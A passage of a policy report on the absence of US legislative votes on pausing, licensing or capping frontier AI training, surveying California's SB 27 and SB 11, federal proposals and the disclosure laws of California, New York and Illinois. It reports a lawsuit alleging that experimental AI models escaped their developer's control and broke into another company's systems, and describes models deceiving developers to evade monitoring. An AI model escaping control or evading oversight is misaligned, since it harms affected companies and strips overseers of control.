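# The absence of legislative votes on pausing or capping frontier AI training

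## What counts as a vote to slow AI development

Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate how companies build artificial intelligence (AI). By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws aimed at the most advanced systems. These laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Some legislators also want to slow development, with bills that would pause certain kinds of AI work, limit the computing power used for it, or make companies wait for official approval. No US legislature is known to have voted on a rule of that kind.

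The claim that legislatures have not voted on slowing AI development requires definitions of both "slowing" and "vote". Legislatures do vote on AI matters such as deepfakes and chatbots for children, and a headline about a "blocked" bill can make readers think a vote took place when none did.

### Models, training and FLOP

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs vast quantities of text and other data through a network of numerical weights and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. Training can use thousands of specialised chips for months.

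Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually define frontier models by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train them. The same abbreviation is also used for operations per second, a measure of speed, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines it that way. The threshold in California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models starting at 10²⁵. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

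The Californian threshold determines which developers must give the state documents and reports. A company that trains a model with ten times as much computing power breaks no rule by doing so. A compute cap would be set in the same unit, but it would forbid training runs above the limit.

### Kinds of rule, from disclosure to pause

The rules that legislators have proposed or enacted differ in how directly they can delay training. The table lists them in order of directness and shows how each would apply to the same imaginary training run, which a company plans to start on 1 March.

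| Kind of rule | What it does | The run planned for 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Obliges the developer to publish safety plans or report incidents, with no duty to stop | Starts on time |
| Outside audit | Obliges the developer to let independent evaluators check its models or safety practices | Starts on time, with evaluators looking on or coming in later |
| Conditional limit | Forbids training or release only when someone finds a stated danger | Starts on time and continues unless the danger turns up |
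| Stop power | Lets an official or a court halt the development or release of a particular model | Starts on time, but an order can end it |
| Licence requirement | Forbids training or release until a public authority approves | Waits for approval, if the licence covers training |
| Compute cap | Sets a ceiling on the computing power for training or AI research | Starts only if it fits under the ceiling |
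| Pause | Stops a kind of development for a set time or until some condition holds | Waits until the pause ends |

Licence requirements, compute caps and pauses are *direct limits*. They restrict a developer before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous. Under a conditional limit or a stop power, the developer may proceed until someone finds a problem, so it matters a great deal who is responsible for checking.

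The measures are ordered by how directly they would slow development, not by how much. A cap set far above anything that companies plan to build would delay nobody. An audit could delay a release by months if evaluators were scarce and the law required developers to wait for their report. Audit rules also vary in strictness. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use outside evaluators, according to CSIS, while California's SB 53 requires them only to disclose whether they did.

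An absolute compute cap limits a company to a fixed amount of compute, while a share cap limits it to a fixed fraction of the compute it has. Under a share cap, a company that may spend a fifth of its chips on AI research can double that research by doubling its chips. SB 27, one of the bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026, includes a share cap. In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through AI bills clause by clause, describes it as "proportional compute limits on AI R&D" and says the bill could also limit how fast and how far AI capabilities advance.

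Legislators often call a pause a moratorium. A package of bills presented by California legislators includes one, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors in a repeating cycle.

Bills do not always fit one row of the table. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed in September 2026 that developers give a new federal AI Safety Board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. As Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, developers would not need the board's approval, so the rule falls short of a licence. It could delay the release of a finished model by some weeks while the company trained the next one. The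 bill would also let the board set enforceable technical standards, which might work as conditional limits, depending on what they required.

The phrase "kill switch" needs similar care. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has a bill that would require developers of advanced models to build one in. But the company would decide when to use it, so the bill gives no official or court the power to stop a model.

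### Where in a bill's life a vote can happen

In Congress and in every state except Nebraska, a bill must pass two chambers. It normally starts in a committee, whose members can amend it and then vote on whether to send it on. In Congress, this session is called a markup. If the committee approves the bill, it can go to the floor, where the full chamber votes. The other chamber then usually repeats the process. The president or governor signs or vetoes the bill, and legislators may vote to override a veto.

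Members also vote on amendments, in committee and on the floor, so a pause on AI training could come to a vote as an amendment to a bill about something else, such as defence or the budget. This report counts a vote at any of these points, including a voice vote, where individual members' votes aren't recorded.

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to move forward before the chamber can decide on the bill itself. At the end of September 2026, a data centre bill fell short of that threshold with 57 votes to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a large energy and infrastructure bill with a provision on data centres' power costs. That vote opened debate on the bill but did not give it final approval, as Greenwood (2026) points out in *Senators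 who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. A procedural vote on a pause would count as a vote, but it would be weaker evidence of what senators think about pausing, since a senator can want to debate a bill they oppose, or support a large package despite disliking one provision.

Introducing a bill does not count as a vote. It shows that at least one member wants the bill or wants to publicize it, but the rest of the chamber has taken no position. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, is typical. Its sponsor introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill's page on the tracking service LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), gives its status as "25% progression",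 which means only that it has been introduced and sent to committee, not that it is a quarter of the way to becoming law.

A press conference counts for even less, because only the members presenting the bill have to take a side. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) covers one held on 23 September, where Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban AI far beyond human ability.

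Requests for unanimous consent cause the most confusion. A senator can ask the chamber to pass or advance a bill immediately, without a roll call, but a single objection blocks the request. Kennedy tried this with the kill switch bill on 16 September 2026, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, arguing that an open-ended mandate might apply to search engines and medical software. The Express Tribune ran the story under the headline *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), but the Senate as a body had made no decision, and the other 98 senators had not had to take a position. On 29 September Warner made the same kind of request for the AI Safety Board bill, and Roll Call reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

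Kennedy's bill covered a safety feature, and Warner's covered standards, access and reporting, so even a full roll call on either would not have been a vote on a direct limit.

### The moratorium that would have bound the states

In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. That was a vote on state regulation, not on pausing AI development. Had the moratorium survived, developers could have gone on training models as before, with fewer rules to follow.

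Lawyers call this pre-emption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. A senator who voted to strip the provision voted to leave states free to regulate, and could do so while opposing every proposed pause or cap. The 99–1 vote is therefore not evidence of support for slowing AI, though it did leave states able to try. Pre-emption has since returned in a narrower form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would override state laws specifically on AI model development for three years.

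### Two tests, and the finding

With these distinctions in place, there are two reasonable ways to ask whether legislators have voted on slowing AI.

Under the *narrow test*, a vote counts only if it is on a direct limit on developing frontier models, meaning a licence requirement, a compute cap or a pause. The vote may be in committee or on the floor, and on a bill or an amendment. A measure that failed would count as much as one that passed, because the question is whether legislators have had to decide.

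Under the *broad test*, votes on conditional limits also count, as do votes on stop powers that the law ties to a finding of danger. Neither test covers votes on disclosure, audits alone, pre-emption or data centres, even though a shortage of data centres might slow training.

Under the narrow test, a search of news coverage and federal bill trackers had found no such vote in Congress or any state legislature as of 8 December 2026. The result under the broad test is less clear because California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required shutting down models past certain levels of risk.

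The finding is fairly reliable for floor votes in Congress, because a Senate or House vote on pausing AI would be national news. Reports from autumn 2026 also describe members who could not get votes on milder bills. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reviewed three senators' AI proposals, including Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and found that none had a date for a vote. The same day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called it doubtful that senators would even manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

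The AI bills that had advanced in Congress by the summer of 2026 dealt with subjects other than slowing AI development. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), current to 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, on non-consensual sexual images. It also lists a bill passed by the Senate that would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes and a package passed by the House on children's online safety. Steptoe warns that the list is selective, so it may omit relevant bills.

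The finding is much weaker for committees and for the states, because it does not rest on a search of congressional amendments, committee votes or state bill trackers. A committee in a small state could have voted down a pause without any national coverage, and a voice vote on an amendment is even easier to miss. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, gives some reassurance about the best-known state proposals. It covers six frontier AI bills from five states, and none of them is a pause, a compute cap or a licensing scheme. But CSIS chose those bills to compare their provisions, not to list every proposal in the country.

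The finding will also soon be out of date. Readers can start updating the federal half with American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which gives each bill's status and draws on Congress.gov every two weeks. California lawmakers have already introduced new bills, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

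## Bills that would pause or cap development, and how far each has got

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their 2027–28 session. The proposals include criminal liability for developers whose models escape human control and state evaluators inside large AI companies, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Two of the bills would limit development. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would restrict the share of computing power that the biggest AI companies use for self-improvement, and a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, apparently SB 11, would pause self-improvement work.

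Members of the US Congress have announced or drafted at least six proposals that would ban, license or block some frontier models. None is known to have got further than referral to a committee.

### SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act

SB 27 would require large frontier developers to publish every month how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release. The bill's limits depend on these reports, because officials can't enforce a limit on a share of computing power without knowing the total.

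The best-known limit is the share cap. Mowshowitz also lists a minimum that companies would have to spend on safety and security, and a delay before they could use a new model for AI research.

The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses each new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Without a delay, the company can start doing this the day it finishes a model. If, for illustration, a company finished a model every four months and had to wait two months before using each one internally, it would do half of its research with the older model. Most accounts describe a delay on internal use, so the company could still sell the new model in the meantime. White describes a broader power for the state to limit the deployment of frontier models.

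The effect of the share cap depends on what counts towards it, and descriptions differ. In The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the cap covers AI systems that build more capable successors. Data Governance Signal and Mowshowitz describe wider caps, the first on computing power used to build more capable systems and the second on AI research and development. Under the narrow version, human researchers could design and train a much larger model without using any of the company's allowance, but under the wider versions the training run would probably count.

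### Whether SB 27's limits apply at once

Press accounts also disagree about whether companies would face any limit before an official acts.

In the Focal's article of 7 December, the cap and the waiting period apply automatically. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters, would review and adjust both every quarter. Monthly reports would give it three sets of figures for each review.

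The Focal's article from the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the office could intervene if "lawmakers" find that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, or delay the internal use of new models. The reference to lawmakers may be a mistake, since an agency normally makes such findings.

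Data Governance Signal reports that the bill would cap computing power, but also that the emergency services office "could" set compute limits, delay internal deployment and require a minimum share for risk mitigation. Any such step would need regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. Those conditions would slow the office down and give companies something to contest in court.

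These accounts are compatible if the bill itself sets a starting cap and a waiting period, and the office needs findings before it can go further. Mowshowitz's summary, which he wrote from the bill's text, supports that reading. He presents the compute limits, the safety minimum and the delay as things the bill does, and uses "potentially" only for limits on the speed and level of AI capabilities. But the summary is short and he endorses the bill, and Becker's own description could fit either reading. The Focal quotes Becker as saying "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back".

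How to count a vote on SB 27 depends on Section 5 of the bill, which Mowshowitz discusses under the heading "Compute Allocation Cap and Speed Limit". If the section caps companies as soon as the law takes effect, the bill is a direct limit, and a committee vote on it would meet the narrow test. If no cap applies until officials find a danger, the bill is a conditional limit and meets only the broad test. Legislators could amend a direct limit into a conditional one, so any future vote has to be classified by the version members voted on.

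### Whom SB 27 would bind, and who supports it

The Focal reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but the article does not name them. Five may be an estimate of how many companies would meet the bill's definition of a large frontier developer, since a law that covered only "the fastest five" would be hard to apply. The sixth-fastest company would be exempt until it overtook one of them.

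The emergency services office could loosen or tighten SB 27's limits at each review, so the bill, unlike a pause, would have no single end point. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits" for the whole proposal, while Mowshowitz uses it only for a limit on how quickly capabilities may advance.

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside person or group that backs it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. SB 27's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bonta is also sponsoring AB 1, an Assembly bill that would strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, an attorney general sponsors a bill only a handful of times a year.

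Bonta's office had sued OpenAI a month earlier. It alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor tests of its models in the summer of 2026, and that experimental versions escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Focal reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. Bonta presents SB 27 as a way to address the problems behind the lawsuit.

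According to White, Becker blames the race between developers for a pace that leaves safety checks behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same press conference, said companies skip basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind. If Becker and Adler are right, a company may resist slowing down alone but accept a rule that also slows its rivals.

Mowshowitz cites support for the bill from Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda hopes Google will back it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had mixed feelings and worried about fractional compute caps. All of them were giving their personal views, which don't commit their companies.

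Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have both expressed support for new AI measures, according to the Focal. This does not mean they support a compute cap. Becerra takes office in January 2027, so he would decide whether to sign or veto SB 27.

### SB 11, the moratorium on self-improvement

McNerney's bill is simpler and has received less coverage. Mowshowitz mentions SB 11, which "would impose an outright moratorium", and SB 13, which he believes would build on AB 1, but he doesn't name the author of either. The San Francisco Focal reports that McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improvement technology and a second measure on continuous oversight by outside evaluators, but it doesn't give bill numbers. The two pairs match well, so SB 11 is very probably McNerney's pause.

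Both the Focal and KTVU call the pause temporary, which leaves open whether it would end on a fixed date or when some condition is met. Companies could plan around a date, but if nobody met the condition, the pause would become a lasting ban.

The scope of the pause depends on how the bill defines self-improvement, and the Focal's articles give two definitions. One is AI that can improve itself "without human intervention", and the other is the process by which AI models build future AI models. Under the first definition, companies could still use AI throughout their research, as long as people stayed involved at some point. A pause based on the second could stop an engineer from asking a model to write training code. Neither version would stop a company from training a larger model with human researchers alone.

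SB 11 is a direct limit under either definition, so a vote on it would clearly meet the narrow test, whereas a vote on SB 27 might not.

### The earliest possible votes in Sacramento

Coverage up to 8 December gives no hearing date for either bill. Under the state constitution, committees and chambers may not act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the chamber's members agree to waive the wait. For bills introduced on 7 December, the first possible day without a waiver is 7 January 2027, three days after the session's main work begins.

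A vote that early is unlikely. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that bill, lists a hearing on 2 April. On a similar timetable, committees would first vote on SB 27 and SB 11 in the spring of 2027. The full Senate would vote after the committees had finished, and the Assembly would then repeat the process. Each bill needs votes from 21 of the 40 senators and 41 of the 80 Assembly members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

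A bill that the California Senate does not pass in 2027 can carry over into the second year of the session, but it lapses if the Senate has not passed it by 31 January 2028. By then, senators will have either voted on a limit to self-improving AI or let both bills lapse.

### Federal bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

Congress, by contrast, is near the end of its two-year term, which finishes on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, but they will have to start the process again.

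Bernie Sanders's bill is the most far-reaching. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Companies could not wait out a permanent ban, but it might not slow them down at first, because they could go on training more capable models until one came close to the forbidden level. Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so much would depend on how the new department decided which training runs were too risky to start. The bill's last known step was a press conference on 23 September 2026.

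The Human Control Over AI Act, from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would make self-improving AI illegal until the federal government had safeguards in place. Offenders could face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government produced the safeguards, so opponents of AI development would have a reason to delay them, and AI companies would have a reason to speed them up. On 29 September, the bill was still a plan.

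Reports in June 2026 also mentioned a five-year moratorium on AI-built AI. No primary source for it has turned up, so the table below omits it.

### Federal powers to license, block or slow models

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals for regulating frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would add to this blocking power.

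Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would limit development the least of these bills. Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main limit is the power to block or suspend a dangerous model. A company could start training without prior approval. A vote on that power would meet only the broad test. The bill's last known formal step is still its referral to a House committee in July.

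Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licence requirement that puts the burden on the developer, because the model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. The licence covers release but not training, so a company waiting for approval could already be training its next model, perhaps with help from the unapproved one. A vote on the bill would meet the narrow test, which includes licences for release, but it would be a weaker measure of support for slowing AI than a vote on a training licence.

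The SAFE AI Act is the closest federal counterpart to SB 27. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would not begin until the autumn of 2028. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs on 19 November, appears to describe the same proposal. Of the three members named in the title, Celeste Maloy of Utah is the Republican.

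In September, a separate group of senators had discussed a draft bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that federal courts would also have had a role. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

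The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. It might therefore have replaced a measure like SB 27 with a weaker kind of limit, since a power to block unsafe models would still allow the others. None of the three proposals that Transformer compares would override stronger state laws.

The news coverage of these federal proposals contains no report of a committee vote on any of their limits, or of an attempt to add one to another bill by amendment. This is weak evidence that no committee voted, because committee records are a better source than the news.

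### Earlier state bills and other countries

SB 1047 is still the closest thing to a precedent in a US legislature. The March 2024 version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, required developers of powerful models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against "critical harms". It also set up a state body to oversee the work. A developer with adequate safeguards could train a model of any size, so the votes that carried the bill through both chambers meet only the broad test.

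Other state bills have received much less attention. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which would have required licences for high-risk AI systems and went to a committee. City councils can pass resolutions in favour of a pause, but these would not bind developers, and they fall outside both tests.

It is an open question whether any parliament outside the United States has voted on a pause, a compute cap or a training licence, because answering it would require searching each parliament's records. The best-known foreign vote on frontier AI took place on 13 March 2024, when the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. The Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but it sets no direct limit on training, such as a ceiling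 on computing power. The vote comes closer to the broad test than to the narrow one.

### Bills and stages as of 8 December 2026

| Proposal | Limit on development | What would end or ease it | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27, California (Becker) | Share cap on computing power for self-improvement or AI research; delay before internal use of new models | Quarterly reviews by the emergency services office | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
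| SB 11, California (apparently McNerney) | Pause on self-improvement work | Temporary; a date or a condition | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders) | Ban on AI far beyond human ability | Nothing; the ban is permanent | Presented 23 September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban on self-improving AI | Federal safeguards | Planned as of 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models | Applies model by model | Sent to House committee in July 2026; since revised |
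| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release | Approval of the model | Put forward by 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow | The government's decision | Discussion draft by 4 December 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Power to block unsafe models | Applies model by model | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| SB 1047, California (Wiener) | Required safeguards, with shutdown past certain levels of risk | Applies model by model | Passed both chambers, vetoed in 2024 |

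## The view that legislators have chosen disclosure over limits

One explanation for the missing vote is that legislators have already chosen to regulate frontier AI through disclosure. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contains a pause, a compute cap or a training licence. The argument relies on *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements are. Voting to regulate some of the country's richest companies is politically riskier than telling a reporter that AI is moving too fast, and legislators have taken that risk to require safety plans and incident reports.

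The three states settled on similar rules within ten months. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two. CSIS sees signs of an "emerging consensus" on safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Michigan bill's author is a Republican, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the approach appeals to some members of both parties.

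Legislators who wanted limits could also have copied SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Illinois legislators went further than California by requiring annual outside audits, but they set no limit on development. Their bill passed the Senate 52–5 on 22 May 2026 and the House 110–0 five days later, according to NBC News figures cited by AnIntent (2026).

### What the three laws require

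In early December 2026, only California's law was in operation. The table compares it with the New York and Illinois laws, which start in 2027. For California, the table uses GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, and for New York, the final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. For Illinois, it uses the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed. Latham & Watkins' summary of the enacted Illinois law gives the same penalties and the same start date for audits.

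| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, final version) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
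| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing before development | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The compute threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train one of the world's largest models and be subject to almost none of these rules.

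The laws mainly require companies to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. The laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escapes human control.

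Companies choose what their frameworks contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could meet the duty to describe its danger thresholds by setting thresholds that no model is likely to reach.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped and hurt nobody, the incident would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In all three states, the reporting deadline drops to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

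The audit is Illinois's main addition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state requirement of its kind. Auditors check whether the developer has met its duties under the law, including following its own framework. They may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee may not depend on the result.

### Whether anything in the laws can stop a training run

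In California, a company can start a training run without asking or telling the state. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. SB 53 gives the office no power to halt a model in response. Only the attorney general can sue a company for not having a framework or not following it, and the law provides only for a civil penalty.

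SB 53 mentions injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. These protect safety staff from retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation, but a judge could not use that section to stop the training.

California's attorney general may have another route to a court order. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, and the state's general law on unfair competition lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. A judge might treat a breach of SB 53 as one. It is unclear whether the judge would then halt a training run, given that the legislature set a maximum penalty of $1 million for the same breach.

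New York's law requires large developers to register. None may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois text has almost the same clause. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Although the clause reads like a licence requirement, neither law lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so a vote on it does not meet the narrow test.

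The penalty for failing to register as required is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid costs. A company that has filed the required paperwork can start training on the day it planned.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules to implement it, and the Act specifically lets the office consider more reporting and publication duties. These could make disclosure more demanding, but they would not cap compute.

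Illinois auditors have no power to stop training either. If they find that a company has ignored its safety plan, they describe the deviation and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because audits happen once a year, a training run of a few months could end before anyone outside the company read about the problem.

### How a company's own plan can bind it

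All three laws can restrict training to some extent because they require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to stop at a danger threshold, it can be penalized for continuing. In effect, the state can enforce a conditional limit that the company set for itself. But the laws don't require any company to make such a promise, so votes for them don't count as votes for conditional limits under the broad test.

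Suppose a company covered by SB 53 has promised to pause training if tests show that a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and not to resume until it has safeguards. Four months into a six-month run, tests show that the model could give such help, but the company finishes the run without pausing.

If the attorney general sues and wins, the penalty for one violation is at most $1 million. SB 1047, officially the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered newly trained models only if the computing power cost more than $100 million. That threshold is a low estimate of the cost of a training run, and the $1 million maximum is 1% of it. For a $1 billion run, the maximum would be 0.1% of the cost. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million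 in about seventeen and a half hours.

The bills that legislators first passed in California and New York had higher penalties. The next table compares the maximum penalty for a first violation. Its New York figures for 2025 come from the original text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| Version | Maximum for a first violation | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
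|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | 10% of the cost of training compute | 10% | 10% |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | $10 million | 10% | 1% |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Illinois law | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |

SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the size of the run, but it would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The original RAISE Act regulated the use and release of models, so the company in the example might not have broken it until training was over. Under SB 1047, however, developers would have had to implement their safety plans as written, and the attorney general could have asked for an injunction. A court could have ordered the company to pause as promised, which would have mattered far more than a 10% penalty.

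SB 53's penalty could be larger than $1 million, because the law does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 60 days of forbidden training as a separate violation, the maximum would be $60 million. That reading is strained, because New York and Illinois legislators explicitly wrote a daily penalty when they wanted one, for missing disclosure statements.

The company might also avoid the penalty by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this at any time, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the example, the company could drop the promise as soon as it saw the test results and then continue training. It would have to tell the public that it had dropped the promise, unless it could justify redacting that part to protect trade secrets or security.

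The rule therefore puts more pressure on companies to be open about abandoning a promise than to keep it. That pressure may be considerable. Customers, employees and investors might react badly if a company dropped its safeguard against biological weapons halfway through a training run, and safety staff have legal protection if they report a secret breach to the attorney general. But the rule also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, because a vague framework is harder to break.

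### Whether the laws explicitly spare development

None of the three laws has a clause that rejects limits on training or promises companies that the state will not impose any. Their texts therefore don't support a stronger version of the view, that the laws *explicitly* avoid constraining AI development.

The closest these bills come to stating a choice of disclosure over limits is a finding near the start of California's SB 53: "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency". The New York legislature adopted the same words, and both legislatures added that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. This explains why legislators wanted disclosure, but doesn't reject stronger measures. The California legislature also anticipated more legislation in its findings, though only for smaller companies and for models behind the frontier. The Illinois bill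 begins with definitions and has no findings.

Two of the laws do prevent local governments from imposing limits. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. California's legislature could still pass a pause on dangerous training, but a city such as San Francisco could not.

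Explicit exemptions for training appear in the stronger bills that did not last. SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models did not apply to purposes "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The original RAISE Act made a similar exception. These exemptions were needed because a broad ban on use could otherwise have covered training too. A disclosure law doesn't need them, so the three enacted laws don't address limits.

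### What legislators passed before the disclosure laws

The California and New York legislatures each first passed a bill with a conditional limit, which is the main difficulty for the view that legislators chose disclosure.

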